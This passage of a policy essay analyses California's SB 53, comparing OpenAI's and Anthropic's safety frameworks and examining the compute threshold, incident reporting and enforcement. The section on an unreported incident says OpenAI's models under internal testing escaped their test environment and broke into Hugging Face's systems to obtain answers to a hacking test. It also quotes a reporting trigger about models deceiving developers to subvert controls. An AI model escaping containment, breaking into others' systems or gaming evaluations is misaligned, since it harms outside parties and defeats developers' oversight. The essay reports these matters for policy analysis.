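| Lower safeguards because of a careless rival only after four checks | Yes | No such clause |
| Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | Not a tracked area | Yes, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |

The promise to halt is therefore not in the document that OpenAI offers California for enforcement. That document mainly covers released models, and internal models only in some cases. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends partly on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI says in the document that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, but it presents this as an example of its caution, not as a rule. The document is stricter in one respect, because it has no clause that frees OpenAI from its commitments based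 on what rivals do.

Anthropic's promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival is careful, are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If California's law covers only Anthropic's compliance framework, the state couldn't fine the company for breaking those promises.

But SB 53 defines a framework by its content rather than its title, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both companies' voluntary policies fit that description well. The attorney general could argue that a developer can't choose which of its protocols the law covers. OpenAI makes this argument easier by writing that its two documents "together describe" its practices. A company would reply that the law requires one published framework and that the company has identified which document that is. This dispute matters less for the ban on false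 statements, because the ban covers what a developer tells people in any document about managing catastrophic risk.

I think the separation is more than a way for companies to avoid obligations. If every voluntary promise became a legal duty, companies would probably promise less and weaken their most demanding policies until their lawyers could accept them. But if the separation remains, the public should read the voluntary document as a statement of intent.

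### Below the line

Outsiders usually can't check whether a model crosses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because developers tend to keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. The threshold is verifiable in principle, since it is a single number that doesn't depend on rivals or on anyone's opinion of the risk. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than that, including some that pushed the frontier forward. His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

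SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, so that stage doesn't bring the models above the threshold. The statute doesn't mention the computing power used to train a larger model whose outputs help to train a smaller one. On this reading, most of the year's Claude models aren't frontier models under SB 53.

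Anthropic itself is very probably still covered. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so one is enough, and the status has no expiry date. Kaplan wrote "most", which suggests that some Claude models did cross the line. A commenter on LessWrong guesses that the Mythos and Fable models were among them. That leaves a covered company whose models are mostly not covered:

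| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to a Claude model below 10²⁶? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Anthropic must have one, but it need only apply to frontier models |
| Publish a report when releasing the model | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | No, though the law encourages it |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Make no misleading statements | Yes about compliance with the framework; mostly no about the model's risks, since "catastrophic risk" here means risk from a frontier model |
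| Protect safety staff who report a danger | Yes, because this part of the law covers general-purpose models of any size |

A developer that had never crossed the line would have none of these duties, however capable its models were.

The threshold becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the level of the European presumption. At that pace, the new threshold would cover the same capability for about two years. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models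 can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. These measures would relate more directly to the danger but be much harder to check than a count of operations.

SB 53 partly addresses the problem by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify them. Only the legislature can change them.

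### An incident that nobody had to report

The law's duty to report incidents has a conjunctive trigger of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a hacking test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why OpenAI may not have had to tell anybody. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four alternatives. Three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The remaining one is

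(model deceives its developer to subvert controls ∧ outside a test designed to elicit this ∧ in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk) → report

Arnold and Llerena think the incident may have met any one of these conditions but doubt that it met all three. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest to establish. They object that reports are meant to produce the information needed to answer such questions, so a developer shouldn't need the answers before it has to report.

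A state emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, as Mission Local reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. McCandlish attributes the gap to the law's compute threshold. Both McCandlish and the official could be right, since a reportable incident must involve a frontier model and fit one of the four descriptions. Later that month OpenAI, which had opposed California's first attempt at such a law, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

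### Nineteen days

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* contrasts this with a June executive order that had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

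The withdrawal resulted from the government's judgement, not from any promise by Anthropic. The condition therefore resembled the self-judged exits in arms treaties, except that the party making the judgement didn't have to carry out the required action. That removes the usual reason for not declaring a trigger met, since the department had little to lose by ordering a withdrawal. The withdrawal clearly bound Anthropic, which none of the penalties in SB 53 has yet been shown to do.

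An official who faces no penalty for a false alarm may raise too many, though, or use the power to favor one company over another. A developer also can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A secret standard may still influence developers, perhaps more widely than a published one, because they have to guess what it covers. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 after only a request from the government.

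SB 53 has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its text is public and a court decides whether a developer broke it, but the fine comes after the release. Hashim and colleagues report that Californian proposals from November would add emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. If the conditions for a shutdown were published and a monitor checked whether they were met, a shutdown would be quicker than a lawsuit and less arbitrary than the June order.

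### The cases so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball also mentions reports of a federal investigation into OpenAI and other developers in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

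In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the allegations as deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance. By early December, less than three weeks after Bonta sued, none of these steps had produced a fine for breaking a framework.

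California could win a public nuisance claim even if OpenAI had fully followed its framework, because that claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. For the deception claim, which is based on what OpenAI told the public, a specific promise would be much easier to prove false than "we take safety seriously" because the state could compare it directly with the company's conduct.
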